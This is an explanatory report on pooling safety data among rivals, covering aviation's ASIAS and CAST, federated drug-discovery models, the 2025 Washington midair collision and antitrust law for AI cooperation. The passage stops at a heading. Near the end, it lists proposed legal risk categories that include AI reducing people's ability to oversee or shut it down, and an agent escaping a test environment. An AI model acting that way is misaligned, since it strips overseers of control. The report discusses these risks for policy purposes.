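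| Date | Airlines | Flights with recorder data | Employees' reports |
|---|---|---|---|
| August 2009 | 22 | – | – |
| 2011 | 40 | 7.7 million | 83,000 |
| January 2013 | 44 | over 9 million | over 136,000 |
| 2020 | 41 | over 31 million | 500,000 |
| About 2022 | 46 | – | – |

The 2009 count comes from a list in AeroSafety World (2009), and the 2011 figures come from Rosenkrans's *No Turning Back* (2011). The 46 airlines in McCollum's count fly more than 99% of US airline operations. Most of the roughly 220 operators in ASIAS today are business-jet operators, flight schools and helicopter companies rather than airlines of this kind, and all 220 or so joined voluntarily. An airline with an FAA-approved flight-data programme must give the agency summary data, but the FAA's *Supporting Statement A* says that sharing with ASIAS is encouraged, not required.

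The protections seem to have worked. Business Aviation Insider's *Sharing Aviation Safety Data Is a Good Thing* (2017) reported no known security breach in the first decade, no enforcement case based on the data, and no airline that had quit because of privacy concerns. The trade association that owns the magazine was urging its members to join, so it had a motive to present the program favorably. Still, the number of airlines that stayed is good evidence that they were satisfied.

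Much of the burden of keeping contributors' data confidential has fallen on the FAA's own inspectors. In 2013, only about 70 FAA accounts had access to the confidential data in ASIAS, and most inspectors never saw any of it. Of the inspectors and analysts who knew of the programme, 74% thought national trends would improve their oversight of airlines. The FAA had promised to provide such trends by 2010, then postponed this to 2015. In a follow-up audit, the Department of Transportation Office of Inspector General (2021) found that inspectors still did not have them.

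That seems more secretive than necessary to protect individual airlines. A national trend based on forty airlines reveals almost nothing about most of them, though a very large one might have grounds to object. The airlines probably worried less that someone could work out one airline's figures by subtraction than that the regulator's enforcement staff would get near a programme that depends on their absence. That worry is understandable, but the secrecy meant that an inspector assigned to an airline with a new type of aircraft could not learn what trouble other airlines had had with it. The National Academies raised a related concern, that restricting who takes part limits how much the programme can draw on others' insights.

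### Who should hold the data

Airlines elsewhere have chosen different hosts. The Flight Data eXchange (FDX) also stores flight data centrally, but the airlines' trade body, the International Air Transport Association (IATA), runs it. Members can compare themselves with de-identified data from many countries. EASA, the EU's aviation regulator, leads Data4Safety, in which airlines, manufacturers, pilots' representatives and national authorities take part. Like ASIAS, it aims to combine flight data with safety reports, weather and air traffic records.

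All three hosts are neutral between airlines, but they are not neutral in every respect. A trade body has no power to punish its members, though outsiders may doubt that it would publicise a problem that embarrassed them all. A regulator can act directly on what it finds, which is why pilots distrusted the FAA's first reporting scheme in 1975. MITRE does not fly aircraft or fine anyone, but it depends on the FAA for money, so airlines rely on the agreements as well as on MITRE's independence.

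### Training a model without moving the data

Drug companies have tried the third design on some of their most closely guarded records. In the MELLODDY project, ten companies, including AstraZeneca, Bayer, GSK, Janssen and Novartis, trained shared models to predict how a compound will behave in laboratory tests. The project ran for three years from June 2019 and had a budget of €18.4 million.

MELLODDY pooled more than safety data. Some of the tests measured toxicity or how the body absorbs and clears a compound, but many measured whether a compound acts on the target of a possible drug. A rival would pay a great deal for that information. MELLODDY therefore shows that companies can pool even commercially valuable data under the right protection.

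The method is called federated learning, and it works in rounds:

1. Every company starts with the same model, which is a large set of numbers (weights) that turn a description of a molecule into a prediction.
2. Each company runs the model on its own compounds and compares the predictions with its own test results. Its computer then calculates how to change the weights to make the errors smaller.
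3. The company sends those changes to a central server. The compounds and test results stay behind.
4. The server adds up the changes from all the companies, adjusts the shared model and sends it back.
5. The companies repeat the process until the model stops improving.

The changes can themselves give away information. Zhu, Liu and Han showed in *Deep Leakage from Gradients* (2019) that an attacker could sometimes reconstruct training images from them. A technique called secure aggregation prevents the server from seeing any one company's changes. Suppose three companies want to add up 4, 7 and 1 without revealing them. Each pair agrees on a secret random number, which one partner adds and the other subtracts. If the secrets are 50 for the first and second companies, 20 for the first and third, and 30 for the second and third, then the companies send:

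- 4 + 50 + 20 = 74
- 7 − 50 + 30 = −13
- 1 − 20 − 30 = −49

Each of the three messages looks meaningless on its own, but the secrets cancel when the messages are added together, giving the correct total of 12 without revealing to the server who sent the 7.

However, a company could still subtract its own changes from the total. In a federation of two, that would reveal the other company's exact changes, while in a federation of ten it would reveal only the combined changes of the other nine. Federated learning removes the need to trust anyone with the raw data, but, like a benchmark, it needs a reasonable number of contributors.

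MELLODDY added another barrier by splitting the model in two. The companies shared the part that learns general patterns about molecules. Each company kept the final part private, which turns those patterns into predictions for its own tests, so it did not have to tell the others what it was testing for. The split also avoided much of the term-matching that had slowed eTOX, the earlier pool of animal studies, because the companies had to agree on how to describe molecules but not on what to call their tests.

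Heyndrickx, Mervin and colleagues (2023) reported the results in *MELLODDY*. The training data held more than 2.6 billion measurements on over 21 million compounds, from more than 40,000 tests. All ten companies got better predictions overall than from models trained on their own data alone, but the gain was modest. In its closing announcement, the project reported improvements of about 4% in sorting compounds into active and inactive, and about 2% in estimating how active they were. The models could also make confident predictions for about 10% more of the new types of molecule.

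The overall gains were smaller than one might have hoped from the largest pool of its kind, because these companies already had enormous collections of their own and the paper found that extra data helped less and less. The gains were markedly larger for tests of safety and of how the body handles a drug. Companies run many of the same standard tests in those areas, so one firm's results probably bear more directly on another's. If so, safety data are easier for firms to share than data on drug targets, and more useful once shared.

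Outside auditors also examined the platform's privacy and security. eTOX had been unable to afford such an audit for its scrambled chemical structures. After the audit, MELLODDY's companies contributed far more sensitive material.

A newer network applies the same approach to OpenFold3, an openly available AI model that predicts the shapes of proteins and how other molecules bind to them. Public data contain relatively few examples of proteins bound to drug-like molecules, while drug companies hold thousands privately. In March 2025 AbbVie and Johnson & Johnson agreed to use software from the company Apheris to improve the model on their own structures without moving the data. Bristol Myers Squibb, Takeda and Astex joined that October. The network's purpose is to design better drugs, and safety is at most a by-product. With five contributors, it is also closer to the dangerous end of the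 table than MELLODDY was.

### Choosing a design

A trusted third party works best when analysts do not know in advance what they are looking for. In aviation, for example, someone has to read a pilot's account, notice that it resembles one from another airline, and pull the radar track for both flights. Because a single breach could expose every contributor, the third party needs strong security as well as a clean reputation.

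Leaving the data with each firm works well for questions that members can specify in advance, such as how often an alarm sounds at each airport. A firm can read every question and disconnect its server if it objects to one. But all the servers have to hold the data in the same format, and an analyst will struggle to match records across them.

Joint training makes sense when members want predictions and each has a lot of data to learn from. A chemist may learn from the model that a compound will probably damage the liver without finding out which rival's failed drug the prediction came from, which is why the method appeals to drug companies. It is a poor way to investigate a near miss, because nobody outside the firm can read the record that would explain it. An airline that wants to know why crews keep setting the wrong altitude needs an account of what happened.

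## Turning pooled data into fewer accidents

Once analysts know why crews keep setting the wrong altitude, somebody has to move a checklist, redraw a chart or pay for new equipment. For US airlines, much of that work falls to the Commercial Aviation Safety Team (CAST), whose members include airlines, manufacturers, unions and the FAA. CAST took up the White House commission's target after the crashes of 1996.

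CAST has one chair from government and one from industry. According to the Flight Safety Foundation (2007), each member organisation sends senior officials who can commit it to specific actions, though they may have to consult colleagues first. CAST needs people with that authority because it cannot issue rules. Airlines adopt its measures voluntarily, as the FAA's *Out Front on Airline Safety* explains.

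### Following one hazard from crash to fix

CAST started from a list of US airline accidents between 1987 and 1996 that killed someone or destroyed the aircraft. One was American Airlines flight 965, which hit a mountain near Cali, Colombia, in December 1995, killing 159 of the 163 people aboard. Nothing was wrong with the aircraft. The industry calls this kind of accident "controlled flight into terrain", and TWA flight 514 had crashed the same way in 1974.

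Joint analysis teams studied such accidents and proposed fixes, and joint implementation teams worked out how to put them into practice (ALPA's *Safer Skies*, from the pilots' union, describes both). The analysts rated each fix from 0 to 6 on three questions. Power is how well the fix would have prevented the accident if it had worked perfectly. Confidence is how sure the analysts are that it will work in practice, and applicability is how relevant it will be to future flights. The score is

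power × (confidence / 6) × (applicability / 6).

A fix therefore scores badly if it fails on any one of the three, however good it is on the others.

The most effective fix for flight into terrain was a better cockpit warning. Older systems measured the height directly below the aircraft, so they gave little notice of a steep mountain ahead. The crew at Cali had about twelve seconds' warning. The newer terrain awareness and warning system (TAWS) compares the aircraft's position with a stored map and looks ahead along its path. According to the Flight Safety Foundation (2009), no aircraft with a working TAWS had ever had such an accident by early 2009. Airlines adopted TAWS partly because the FAA made it compulsory in 2000, giving airliners already in service until 2005 to install it.

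Crews learn to doubt a warning system that often goes off when nothing is wrong. Pooled flight data can reveal these false warnings. The following example uses invented figures to show how this could work.

Suppose analysts find 60 terrain warnings per 10,000 arrivals at one airport and about 5 at similar airports. Several airlines have the problem, in different types of aircraft. Radar tracks show that controllers are sending aircraft over a ridge at a permitted height, but the aircraft are descending fast enough for the computer to predict a crash. The analysts compare three fixes:

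| Fix | Power | Confidence | Applicability | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tell crews to expect the warning | 2 | 3 | 5 | 0.8 |
| Keep aircraft higher over the ridge | 5 | 5 | 4 | 2.8 |
| Update the software in the warning computers | 4 | 4 | 6 | 2.7 |

The top two options have nearly the same score, so the members choose between them on cost. They pick the altitude change because the FAA can make it by itself, while the software update would require every airline to pay for work on its fleet.

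With 30,000 arrivals a year, the airport would normally have 180 warnings. If it has 45 in the year after the change, chance is not a plausible explanation for the drop. Analysts also need to check that aircraft kept higher over the ridge are not reaching the runway too high and too fast, because then the fix would have replaced false warnings with unstable approaches.

CAST tracks the accidents themselves nationwide over many years. It sorts them into the shared categories described earlier and checks whether the types it has tackled are becoming less common, according to the FAA's *Fatalities by CICTT Aviation Occurrence Categories* (2023).

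### What the 83% figure measures

CAST aimed to cut the risk of dying on a US commercial flight by 80% by 2007. An online summary, *CAST Safety Enhancements*, reports a fall of 83% and credits CAST's measures. The FAA gives the same figure for 1998 to 2008 but also credits "new aircraft, regulations, and other activities".

CAST measures risk in "full planeload equivalents". An accident that kills everyone aboard counts as 1, and one that kills a quarter of them counts as 0.25. The Cali crash counts as 159/163, or 0.98. Adding these up and dividing by the number of flights gives

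fatality risk = Σ (deaths aboard / people aboard) / flights.

This is roughly the chance that a person on a randomly chosen flight will die, and an 83% fall leaves about a sixth of that risk. Many other measures exist, such as fatal accidents per million departures, and the statistician Arnold Barnett wrote in *Measure for Measure* (2007) that experts had not agreed on the best one. Under CAST's measure, a crash that kills the two pilots of a cargo jet counts the same as one that kills everyone on a full airliner.

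The figure also depends on which years are compared. The Commercial Aviation Safety Team (CAST) uses a decade as its baseline, which evens out good and bad luck, but a shorter period at the other end of the comparison would not. CAST's *2000–2022 Fatality Risk Pareto* (2023) counts 65 accidents and 13.9 planeload equivalents, or about 0.6 planeloads a year. If every fatal crash killed everyone aboard, a three-year period at that rate would have no fatal crashes 16% of the time and three or more 27% of the time. In February 2009, just after the celebrated decade ended, a Colgan Air turboprop crashed near Buffalo and killed all 49 people aboard.

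Flying was already becoming safer before CAST existed. According to a study summarised by the Flight Safety Foundation, a passenger's chance of dying on a flight worldwide fell from one in 750,000 in 1978–1987 to one in 1.3 million in the next decade and one in 2.7 million in 1998–2007. Those are falls of 42% and 52%. If the US risk would also have halved anyway, the older trend accounts for 50 of the 83 percentage points. The other 33 reflect everything that made the US do better than the trend, including luck.

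This split is crude, because the worldwide figures include American flights and airlines elsewhere bought the same cockpit warning systems. But other evidence also points to causes older than CAST. Baker, Qiang and colleagues (2008), in *Pilot error in air carrier mishaps*, examined 558 US airline mishaps and found that the share involving pilot error fell from 42% in 1983–1987 to 25% in 1998–2002. Training also improved during CAST's decade. The Flight Safety Foundation ran its own worldwide campaign on safer approaches and landings from 2001 and had distributed more than 40,000 training kits by early 2009.

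Pooled flight data can explain very little of the 83%, because ASIAS did not start until October 2007. CAST chose its first measures mainly by studying accident investigations, most of which were public. The figure is better evidence for the value of rivals studying accidents together and committing to the fixes. CAST probably deserves more credit for getting airlines to adopt good ideas quickly than for the ideas themselves, since TAWS, for example, would have saved lives without CAST.

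CAST's next goal was to halve the risk again between 2010 and 2025. US passenger airlines went almost sixteen years after the Buffalo crash without another major one. This record is more relevant for judging ASIAS because the pool existed throughout, though worldwide risk also fell by about two-thirds between 1998–2007 and 2008–2017. In 2025, the goal's final year, a collision in Washington killed everyone on an airliner in January, and a UPS cargo jet crashed in Louisville in November, killing its three crew. The two accidents add two planeload equivalents, more than three times the annual average for 2000–2022.

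### Plenty of data, little prediction

Auditors doubted for years that ASIAS was turning its data into warnings. By 2013 it held confidential voluntary data covering 95% of airline operations, but the DOT Office of Inspector General judged that the FAA was still years from using them to predict risks. In 2021 the Office found that inspectors made little use even of the non-confidential data. The inspectors had no guidance on how to use these data and could get similar information from other FAA databases. The FAA agreed to the auditors' requests to set better priorities for ASIAS, improve the data that inspectors receive and explain what the non-confidential data were for.

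### The collision near Reagan National Airport

On the evening of 29 January 2025, an Army Black Hawk helicopter and a PSA Airlines jet flying for American Airlines collided over the Potomac River, half a mile from Washington's Reagan National Airport. All 67 people on the two aircraft died. It was the country's deadliest aviation accident since November 2001.

The helicopter was following Route 4, a charted path that ran along the east bank of the river and passed beneath the approach to runway 33. The NTSB's *Midair Collision over the Potomac River* (2026) calculates that a helicopter directly over the bank at the route's maximum height of 200 feet would have passed about 75 feet below a landing airliner. The Black Hawk was above that limit when the two aircraft collided at about 278 feet. Its crew had told the controller that they could see the jet and would keep clear of it, but neither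 crew saw the other aircraft in time.

Several organisations already held records of close encounters between helicopters and airliners near the airport. How common these seemed depended on what an analyst counted:

| What was counted | Average a month | Who had the data before the crash |
|---|---|---|
| Passes within one nautical mile sideways and 400 feet vertically | 390 | FAA air traffic managers, ASIAS |
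| Cockpit traffic alerts caused by helicopters | 111 | Airlines (their own flights), ASIAS |
| Passes within 1,000 feet on Routes 1 and 4 | 66 | FAA air traffic managers |
| Passes within 500 feet on Routes 1 and 4 | 5.6 | FAA air traffic managers |
| Passes within 1,500 feet sideways and 200 feet vertically | 2.2 | FAA air traffic managers, ASIAS |
| Airline pilots' ASAP reports of close calls | 1.5 | Airlines (their own pilots), ASIAS |
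| Army near-miss reports | 0 | Army |

The top row comes from 15,214 encounters between October 2021 and December 2024, a number that drew wide attention after the crash. It overstates the danger, since a mile is a long way when the helicopter pilot can see the airliner and is avoiding it. The 85 much closer passes in the same period are harder to excuse. There was no agreed threshold for how close was too close. Price (2026), in *Midair Collision Involving US Army PAT25 and PSA Airlines Flight 5342*, explains that early estimates conflicted and that the NTSB had to form a group to reconcile them.

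PSA had joined ASIAS and checked its data every month, although new data took three to six months to appear. It found no unusual risk of collision at Reagan National. One standard measure, how often airliners' collision-avoidance computers instruct crews to climb or descend to avoid nearby traffic, would have reassured it. Crews near the airport received these instructions on 13.9 of every 10,000 flights, compared with 21.7 nationally, which ranked the airport 114th of 257.

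But the computer gives no orders below about 900 feet, where an order to descend could be fatal, and the worst conflicts on Route 4 were below that height. It still gives simple traffic alerts there. From 2021 to 2024, helicopters near the airport set off 5,328 alerts but only 78 orders. About half of the commercial aircraft using the airport were not set up to record the alerts, so 5,328 was probably an undercount.

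The Army had even less information. It did not take part in ASIAS, did not ask the FAA for data and did not monitor its helicopters' flight data for safety. Defense Department policy required this monitoring, but it was never funded. After the crash, the FAA found that 260 of 523 helicopter flights on the relevant stretch of Route 4 had exceeded the height limit at least once. Helicopter crews often did not know they had set off an alarm, because it sounded only in the airliner. When one helicopter operator learned that its aircraft were involved in such events, it changed its procedures. This is the best evidence for sharing from this case, since a simple notice was enough to change what pilots did.

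### Why nobody acted

The FAA's air traffic organisation had nearly all of the data, so lack of access does not excuse its failure. Jennifer Homendy, who chairs the NTSB, explains that failure in *On The NTSB Final Report on the DCA Midair Collision* (2026). An automated system flagged 874 potentially risky encounters around the airport between June 2022 and May 2025, but the staff who reviewed them classified none as a near midair collision. They mostly looked for broken rules, and an encounter can be dangerous even when no one breaks a rule.

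The tower's own controllers saw these warning signs before the crash, though an analyst watching hundreds of airports might reasonably have missed them. After a helicopter and a regional jet nearly collided in almost the same place in 2013, the controllers formed a working group and proposed moving or removing that part of Route 4. Nothing happened, and members could not recall senior managers ever explaining why. The group also asked for "hotspots" on the helicopter chart, but the FAA refused because its charting rules reserved that term for hazards on the ground.

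The controllers had identified the hazard and proposed a fix, but unlike the officials on CAST, they could not commit their organisation to anything. Some staff also told investigators that they feared retaliation for raising safety problems.

In *Midair Collision PSA Airlines Bombardier CRJ700 Airplane and Sikorsky UH-60 Military Helicopter*, the NTSB's statement of probable cause first cites the FAA's placement of the route, its failure to review the route and the available data regularly, and its failure to act on recommendations. The statement later lists the "absence of effective data sharing and analysis" as a contributing factor. That order seems right because, although better sharing could have alerted the Army and PSA, the FAA could have moved the route using information it already had.

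### What has changed since

The FAA removed the dangerous section of Route 4 from its charts on 14 March 2025, 44 days after the crash. The next month it published a study of helicopter routes at other airports, using radar data it had not used for this purpose before. It promised a separate review of Reagan National, but as of January 2026 the NTSB did not know of any completed review. The FAA has also begun to replace its separate safety management systems with one for the whole agency.

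Four of the NTSB's 50 recommendations deal directly with shared data. The NTSB wants the FAA to define "close proximity encounter" and publish a database of such encounters. It also wants the FAA to notify everyone involved in a near miss while the records still exist. It wants the inspector general to audit data sharing at air traffic facilities and publish the results, and the FAA to involve outside organisations after the audit. In July 2026, Homendy said the country was "no closer" to fixing many of the gaps.

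Congress has concentrated on equipment. On 7 December 2026, leaders of the relevant House and Senate committees announced a deal on the ROTOR Act. By 2031, aircraft would have to carry receivers that show nearby traffic (Blair, *Congressional leaders reach bipartisan aviation safety deal following deadly 2025 crash*, 2026). Aircraft on special high-security missions would be exempt (JC Post, *Moran celebrates safety reform deal to prevent another DC midair collision*, 2026), and both chambers still had to vote. In the NTSB's simulation, such a receiver would have warned PSA's crew 59 seconds before the collision. The alert they actually received came about 19 seconds before and did not tell them where to look. The Senate's earlier version of the bill would also have improved data sharing between the FAA and the military, according to DLA Piper (2026).

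### Telling a working exchange from an idle one

Exchanges often publish how many members and records they have, but these figures are weak evidence of whether the exchanges prevent accidents. ASIAS grew from 42 participants in 2012 to more than 250 in 2024, but that growth did not draw attention to Route 4. Employees may file more reports simply because they trust the programme more.

Outsiders learn more from a public list of changes if it gives the finding behind each change, who adopted it and when. An exchange can publish this without exposing contributors, and CAST already publishes descriptions of its safety measures. The dates would show how long members take to act. At Reagan National, almost twelve years passed between the near miss in 2013 and the removal of the route. The FAA needed only 44 days to remove it in the end, so technical difficulty does not explain the delay.

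Rejected proposals should also appear, with reasons. Airlines already have to record such reasons under ASAP, but the controllers in Washington could not recall being given a reason for Route 4. A reason like the one about hotspots would probably have embarrassed the FAA if pilots could have read it.

Outsiders can also check whether the organisations that could cause an accident are members of the data-sharing programme. Military aircraft made 79% of the helicopter flights on the routes near Reagan National Airport, yet the Army was not in ASIAS.

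A measure of success should get worse if the hazard grows. The count of collision-avoidance orders failed this test, because more helicopters at 200 feet would have barely changed it. An exchange should choose its measures before it knows the results, keep the definitions fixed, and let someone outside it check the underlying records. Even the NTSB could see the combined radar data on close encounters only under its agreement with the ASIAS board.

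## Keeping the exchange within competition law

American, Delta and United were early participants in the network of flight-data archives that preceded ASIAS. In 1992 the US Justice Department had accused these three airlines and five others of fixing fares through a different shared database. Under competition law (antitrust law in the US), rivals are fairly free to pool records of unstable approaches but may not coordinate prices. The difficult cases fall between these two, when firms that meet to discuss safety also agree on how much safety to offer, or how soon.

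### Why the law distrusts agreements among rivals

Companies that have to guess what their rivals will do usually offer customers better products and lower prices. Section 1 of the Sherman Act, the main US antitrust law since 1890, therefore prohibits agreements that unreasonably restrain competition. A company that breaks it can face a criminal fine of up to $100 million, and its managers can go to prison for up to ten years. Customers can sue for three times what they lost.

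Courts condemn a few kinds of agreement, such as those to fix prices or divide up customers, outright, or "per se". The plaintiff has to prove only that the rivals agreed, and a good motive is no defence. Courts judge most other agreements by their effects, under the "rule of reason". The plaintiff must first show substantial harm to competition. The defendants can reply that the agreement also helps competition, perhaps by making a better product possible, and the plaintiff can answer that a less restrictive agreement would have achieved the same benefit. European law similarly distinguishes agreements that restrict competition by their object from those that do so by their effect.

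Courts normally judge exchanges of information under the rule of reason. *Todd v. Exxon* (2001) concerned oil companies that shared salary data. The federal appeals court treated an exchange as more suspicious if the data were current, specific to individual firms and hidden from the public. A de-identified benchmark of unstable landing approaches is also hidden from the public, but airlines could not use it to set fares.

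Safety is a weak defence for restricting competition. In 1978 the Supreme Court considered a rule of the National Society of Professional Engineers that stopped its members from bidding against one another on price. The society argued that low bids would lead to dangerous buildings. The Court refused to weigh that argument, because Congress had decided in favour of competition and only Congress could make an exception.

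An exchange of information can also hold a cartel together by exposing members who cheat. Suppose n firms agree to hold back, and each earns a profit of 1 a month. A cheat takes the whole market and earns n a month until the others notice, T months later. After that they all compete so hard that nobody earns anything. If a firm values next month's profit at δ times this month's, keeping the agreement pays when

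δ^T ≥ 1 − 1/n.

With four firms and δ = 0.95, the agreement is stable only if the other firms detect cheating within about five and a half months. If detection would normally take a year, the agreement would fail, but an exchange that cut the delay to one month would make it stable.

Shared data can help rival firms enforce an agreement to hold back discounts or more advanced AI models. If AI developers shared the dates of training runs and launches, they could check that everyone was honouring a safety pause, but they could also use those dates to police a cartel. Sharing information about capabilities therefore carries legal as well as commercial risks.

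### Three cases of alleged or admitted collusion

Airlines used the database in the 1992 case, which belonged to the Airline Tariff Publishing Company, to send fares to one another and to travel agents. They could post a fare with a future start date, before anyone could buy it. For example, an airline that wanted to raise a $200 fare to $230 could post the higher fare with a start date two weeks away. If its rivals posted the same increase, all of them went ahead; otherwise, the airline withdrew it without having lost a customer. The government also alleged that airlines used codes to link fares on different routes, so that one airline could offer to drop a discount on a rival's route if the rival dropped a discount on one of the first airline's routes.

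The Justice Department put the possible cost to passengers at up to $1.9 billion. Two airlines settled immediately and the other six in 1994, all without admitting wrongdoing. The settlements barred most advance announcements of fare increases but left the database running, because travel agents needed it.

From the 1950s the big American carmakers researched pollution controls together and shared patents without charging royalties. In January 1969 the Justice Department brought an antitrust case accusing them of using the arrangement to slow the technology down. By the department's account, they agreed in 1964 to tell California that they could not fit exhaust controls before the 1967 model year. When the state approved devices made by outside suppliers, the carmakers found that they could fit the controls to 1966 models. They settled later in 1969 without admitting wrongdoing and accepted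 a ban on exchanging confidential emissions technology.

The European case is closest to a dispute about AI safety, because the companies broke competition law without discussing prices. Between 2009 and 2014, engineers from Daimler, BMW and the Volkswagen group met regularly to discuss a system that cleans diesel exhaust by injecting a fluid called AdBlue. They reached an understanding on the size of the fluid tanks and how far a car should travel between refills. This assured each company that the others would not clean exhaust much better than the law required. All three admitted their part, and in July 2021 the European Commission fined Volkswagen and BMW a total of €875 million. Daimler paid nothing because it had reported the cartel.

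The Commission did not object to the engineers' joint work on a standard filler neck, quality standards for the fluid and a shared software platform for dosing it. The companies could agree on how to build and measure the system, but each had to decide for itself how clean its cars would be. The drug companies' kidney work stayed within the same limit. Merck and Novartis agreed on how to grade tissue damage in rats, but each still decided alone which drugs were safe enough to develop.

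### Lawful ways to cooperate

The simplest protection is a narrow scope. Members write down what they will exchange, agree not to discuss prices or business plans, and have a lawyer check the agenda. A trusted third party also helps by giving rivals less reason to talk directly. ASIAS and PSTC both depend mainly on this approach, and neither needed Congress to exempt it from antitrust law.

The National Cooperative Research and Production Act guarantees that courts will judge a joint research venture, which can include collecting and exchanging research information, under the rule of reason. Members who notify the federal antitrust agencies, the Justice Department and the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), within 90 days of signing a written agreement are liable only for actual losses if they are later sued, instead of three times as much. The government publishes the members' names and the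 venture's purpose. The Pistoia Alliance, through which drug companies develop common data standards, has used this route since 2009.

Firms can also ask antitrust enforcers to review a plan in advance. The Justice Department issues business review letters stating whether it intends to challenge a plan, and the FTC issues advisory opinions. In 2000 the department cleared a plan for electricity companies to share information about cyber threats. These letters often take months, but the agencies can work faster. During the COVID-19 pandemic, they issued a joint statement on cooperation and promised to answer requests related to public health within seven days.

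None of this stops a customer from suing, which is one reason Congress passed the Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act in December 2015. Companies had hesitated to share details of attacks, and doubts remained even after the two agencies announced in April 2014 that antitrust law should not prevent such sharing. Under the act, private firms do not violate antitrust law by sharing cyber-threat information for security purposes. That would cover technical details of a break-in at an AI company, but not clearly a finding that a model can help someone make a biological weapon. The protection is also not permanent, and Congress let it lapse for six weeks in autumn 2025.

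### The guidance that disappeared

Lawyers also relied on the Antitrust Guidelines for Collaborations Among Competitors, which the FTC and the Justice Department published in 2000 and withdrew in December 2024. According to Mondaq's *The FTC and DOJ Seek Public Comment on Antitrust Guidance*, the agencies explained that the text did not reflect later court decisions. Andrew Ferguson, who now chairs the FTC, has since said that the withdrawal "left millions of businesses in the dark". In February 2026 the agencies asked for comments on a replacement by 24 April. In mid-November, antitrust specialists were still asking for guidance on AI.

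The old guidelines included "safety zones" for collaborations to which the agencies would not normally object. One covered collaborations whose members had a combined market share of no more than 20%. Another covered research collaborations with at least three independent rivals outside the group. An exchange that included nearly every leading AI developer would probably have fallen outside both zones, so restoring the old guidelines would do little to reassure its lawyers.

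An older safety zone for hospitals and doctors would be a better model. It allowed surveys of prices and wages if a third party ran them, the data were more than three months old, and each figure drew on at least five providers, with none supplying more than 25% of it. The agencies withdrew it in 2023. In *The Prompt* (2026), a survey of former enforcers and other antitrust experts by the U.S. Chamber of Commerce, a business lobby group, one expert asked the agencies to revive it and said lawyers in many industries had relied on it for nearly three decades.

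These conditions resemble the defences against subtraction described earlier. With five equal contributors, one that subtracts its own data from the total still has 87% of its original uncertainty about any other contributor's data. The 25% limit prevents one contributor from dominating the total, which a minimum number of contributors alone would not do. But the three-month delay would make a warning about an attack in progress useless, so AI developers would need different rules for urgent technical alerts.

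### The case for a new exemption

Supporters of an AI exemption argue that the existing routes are too slow. Just Security's *Antitrust Uncertainty and AI Security Collaboration*, written by people who helped shape the proposal in Congress, describes researchers who find a weakness that also affects a competitor's model. They need to contact the competitor quickly, but their company's lawyers cannot confidently let them. In this view, the research-venture law is little help because such contacts rarely involve a formal contract.

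Their main example is distillation, training one AI model on the outputs of another to copy its abilities. *The Collaboration on Adversarial Threats and Security Risks Act*, a bill summary from Senator Adam Schiff's office, reports that Anthropic caught Chinese laboratories using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to collect more than 16 million exchanges with its models. The average was fewer than 700 exchanges per account, so many of the accounts may have looked ordinary on their own. Developers could spot such campaigns sooner by comparing suspicious accounts and network addresses. But Chris Meserole, who runs the Frontier Model Forum, testified that antitrust concerns had kept its members from even discussing how to counter distillation.

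Just Security argues that fear of antitrust law is a central obstacle, but concedes that competitive pressure and personal rivalries may also limit cooperation. Much of the evidence for this fear comes from the companies and from advocates of the bill, and the fear gives companies a convenient reason not to help a competitor. Encode AI's Sunny Gandhi used this as an argument for legal protection, saying that companies would then "lose the excuse for staying silent".

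The claim that the research-venture law cannot help also seems too strong. MLCommons, the consortium behind the AILuminate safety test, has filed notices under that law since 2020. A permanent exchange could also file notices and set rules for urgent contacts between researchers. This would not help two firms outside any exchange, and members could still be sued for actual damages.

### What the Schiff–Banks bill would allow

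On 23 July 2026, Senators Adam Schiff, a Democrat, and Jim Banks, a Republican, introduced the U.S. Senate's *Collaboration on Adversarial Threats and Security Risks Act*. Bob Latta and George Whitesides led a House version. It would create an antitrust safe harbor, a rule that shields a defined kind of cooperation from liability, for work on six "covered" risks:

- China, Russia, Iran or North Korea steals, distils or weaponises AI in a way that seriously threatens national security.
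- AI substantially helps someone develop or use a chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear or offensive cyber weapon.
- AI disrupts critical infrastructure, with a significant effect on security or public health.
- AI substantially reduces people's ability to oversee it, control it or shut it down.
- AI improves itself, or other AI, in a way that creates a substantial risk of one of the harms above.
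- Someone gains unauthorised access to AI and thereby creates such a risk, or does so for one of the four countries.

An agent that escapes from a test environment could fall under the fourth risk. A chatbot that gives a patient bad medical advice would probably fall under none of the risks, although developers could also learn from one another's records of such cases.

The main clauses treat information and restraint separately:

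| Subject | What the bill provides | Consequence |
|---|---|---|
| Sharing information or help | Allowed in good faith and for the exclusive purpose of dealing with a covered risk | Other purposes may make up no more than an "insubstantial part" |
| Receiving information | The recipient must use it for security and limit other uses | A safety team could not simply pass it to the product team |
| Coordinated delay | Firms may agree to limit training, testing, release or use to reduce a covered risk | They must first send the Justice Department a notice describing the risk and the restriction |
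| Burden of proof | The company must prove its good faith and exclusive purpose | Customers can still sue, and the company may have to defend itself in court |
| Price-fixing and boycotts | The sharing clause does not permit them | The delay clause has no matching limit |
| Court orders | The government can seek to stop conduct that fails the test or is likely to increase covered risks overall | Harm to competition is not enough if the firms meet the test |

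The controls on a coordinated delay are weak for an agreement that could affect a whole industry. The firms have to notify the department, but they need no approval and do not have to wait for a reply. The department would have to keep the notice secret, so customers and smaller developers might not learn of the agreement. A judge would consider whether a shorter or narrower delay would have worked only as evidence of the firms' purpose.

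The sponsors' materials make the safeguards sound broader than they are. Office of Senator Jim Banks' *Sens. Banks and Schiff Introduce Bill to Help American AI Companies* (2026) describes an explicit prohibition on price-fixing and boycotts, but the bill applies that prohibition only to the sharing clause. If four developers agreed to withhold a dangerous model from everyone except large, established customers, they could defend this as a limit on release, although a start-up left without access might call it a boycott. The developers would still have to prove that security was their exclusive purpose.

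That test could also cause trouble for the bill's main example, because a developer that blocks distillation protects its own revenue as well as national security. Just Security expects the test to prevent abuse, and a court might well treat the extra revenue as a side effect rather than a purpose. But the bill is meant to reassure cautious company lawyers, and they could not be sure of that outcome in advance.

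The bill has broad support, including from Google, AI safety groups and a scholar at the conservative Heritage Foundation. Its most informative supporter may be Gail Slater of American Compass, who ran the Justice Department's Antitrust Division until early 2026. Slater acknowledged that sharing information among rivals can harm competition but thought the exemption was carefully drafted.

Gold (2026) reported in *Senators sought to add AI antitrust exemption to defense bill* on 17 September that senators had also secured a narrow antitrust exemption in the annual defence bill earlier in the year. It had not become law by then, and events that month made any exemption much more controversial.

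### The September lawsuit

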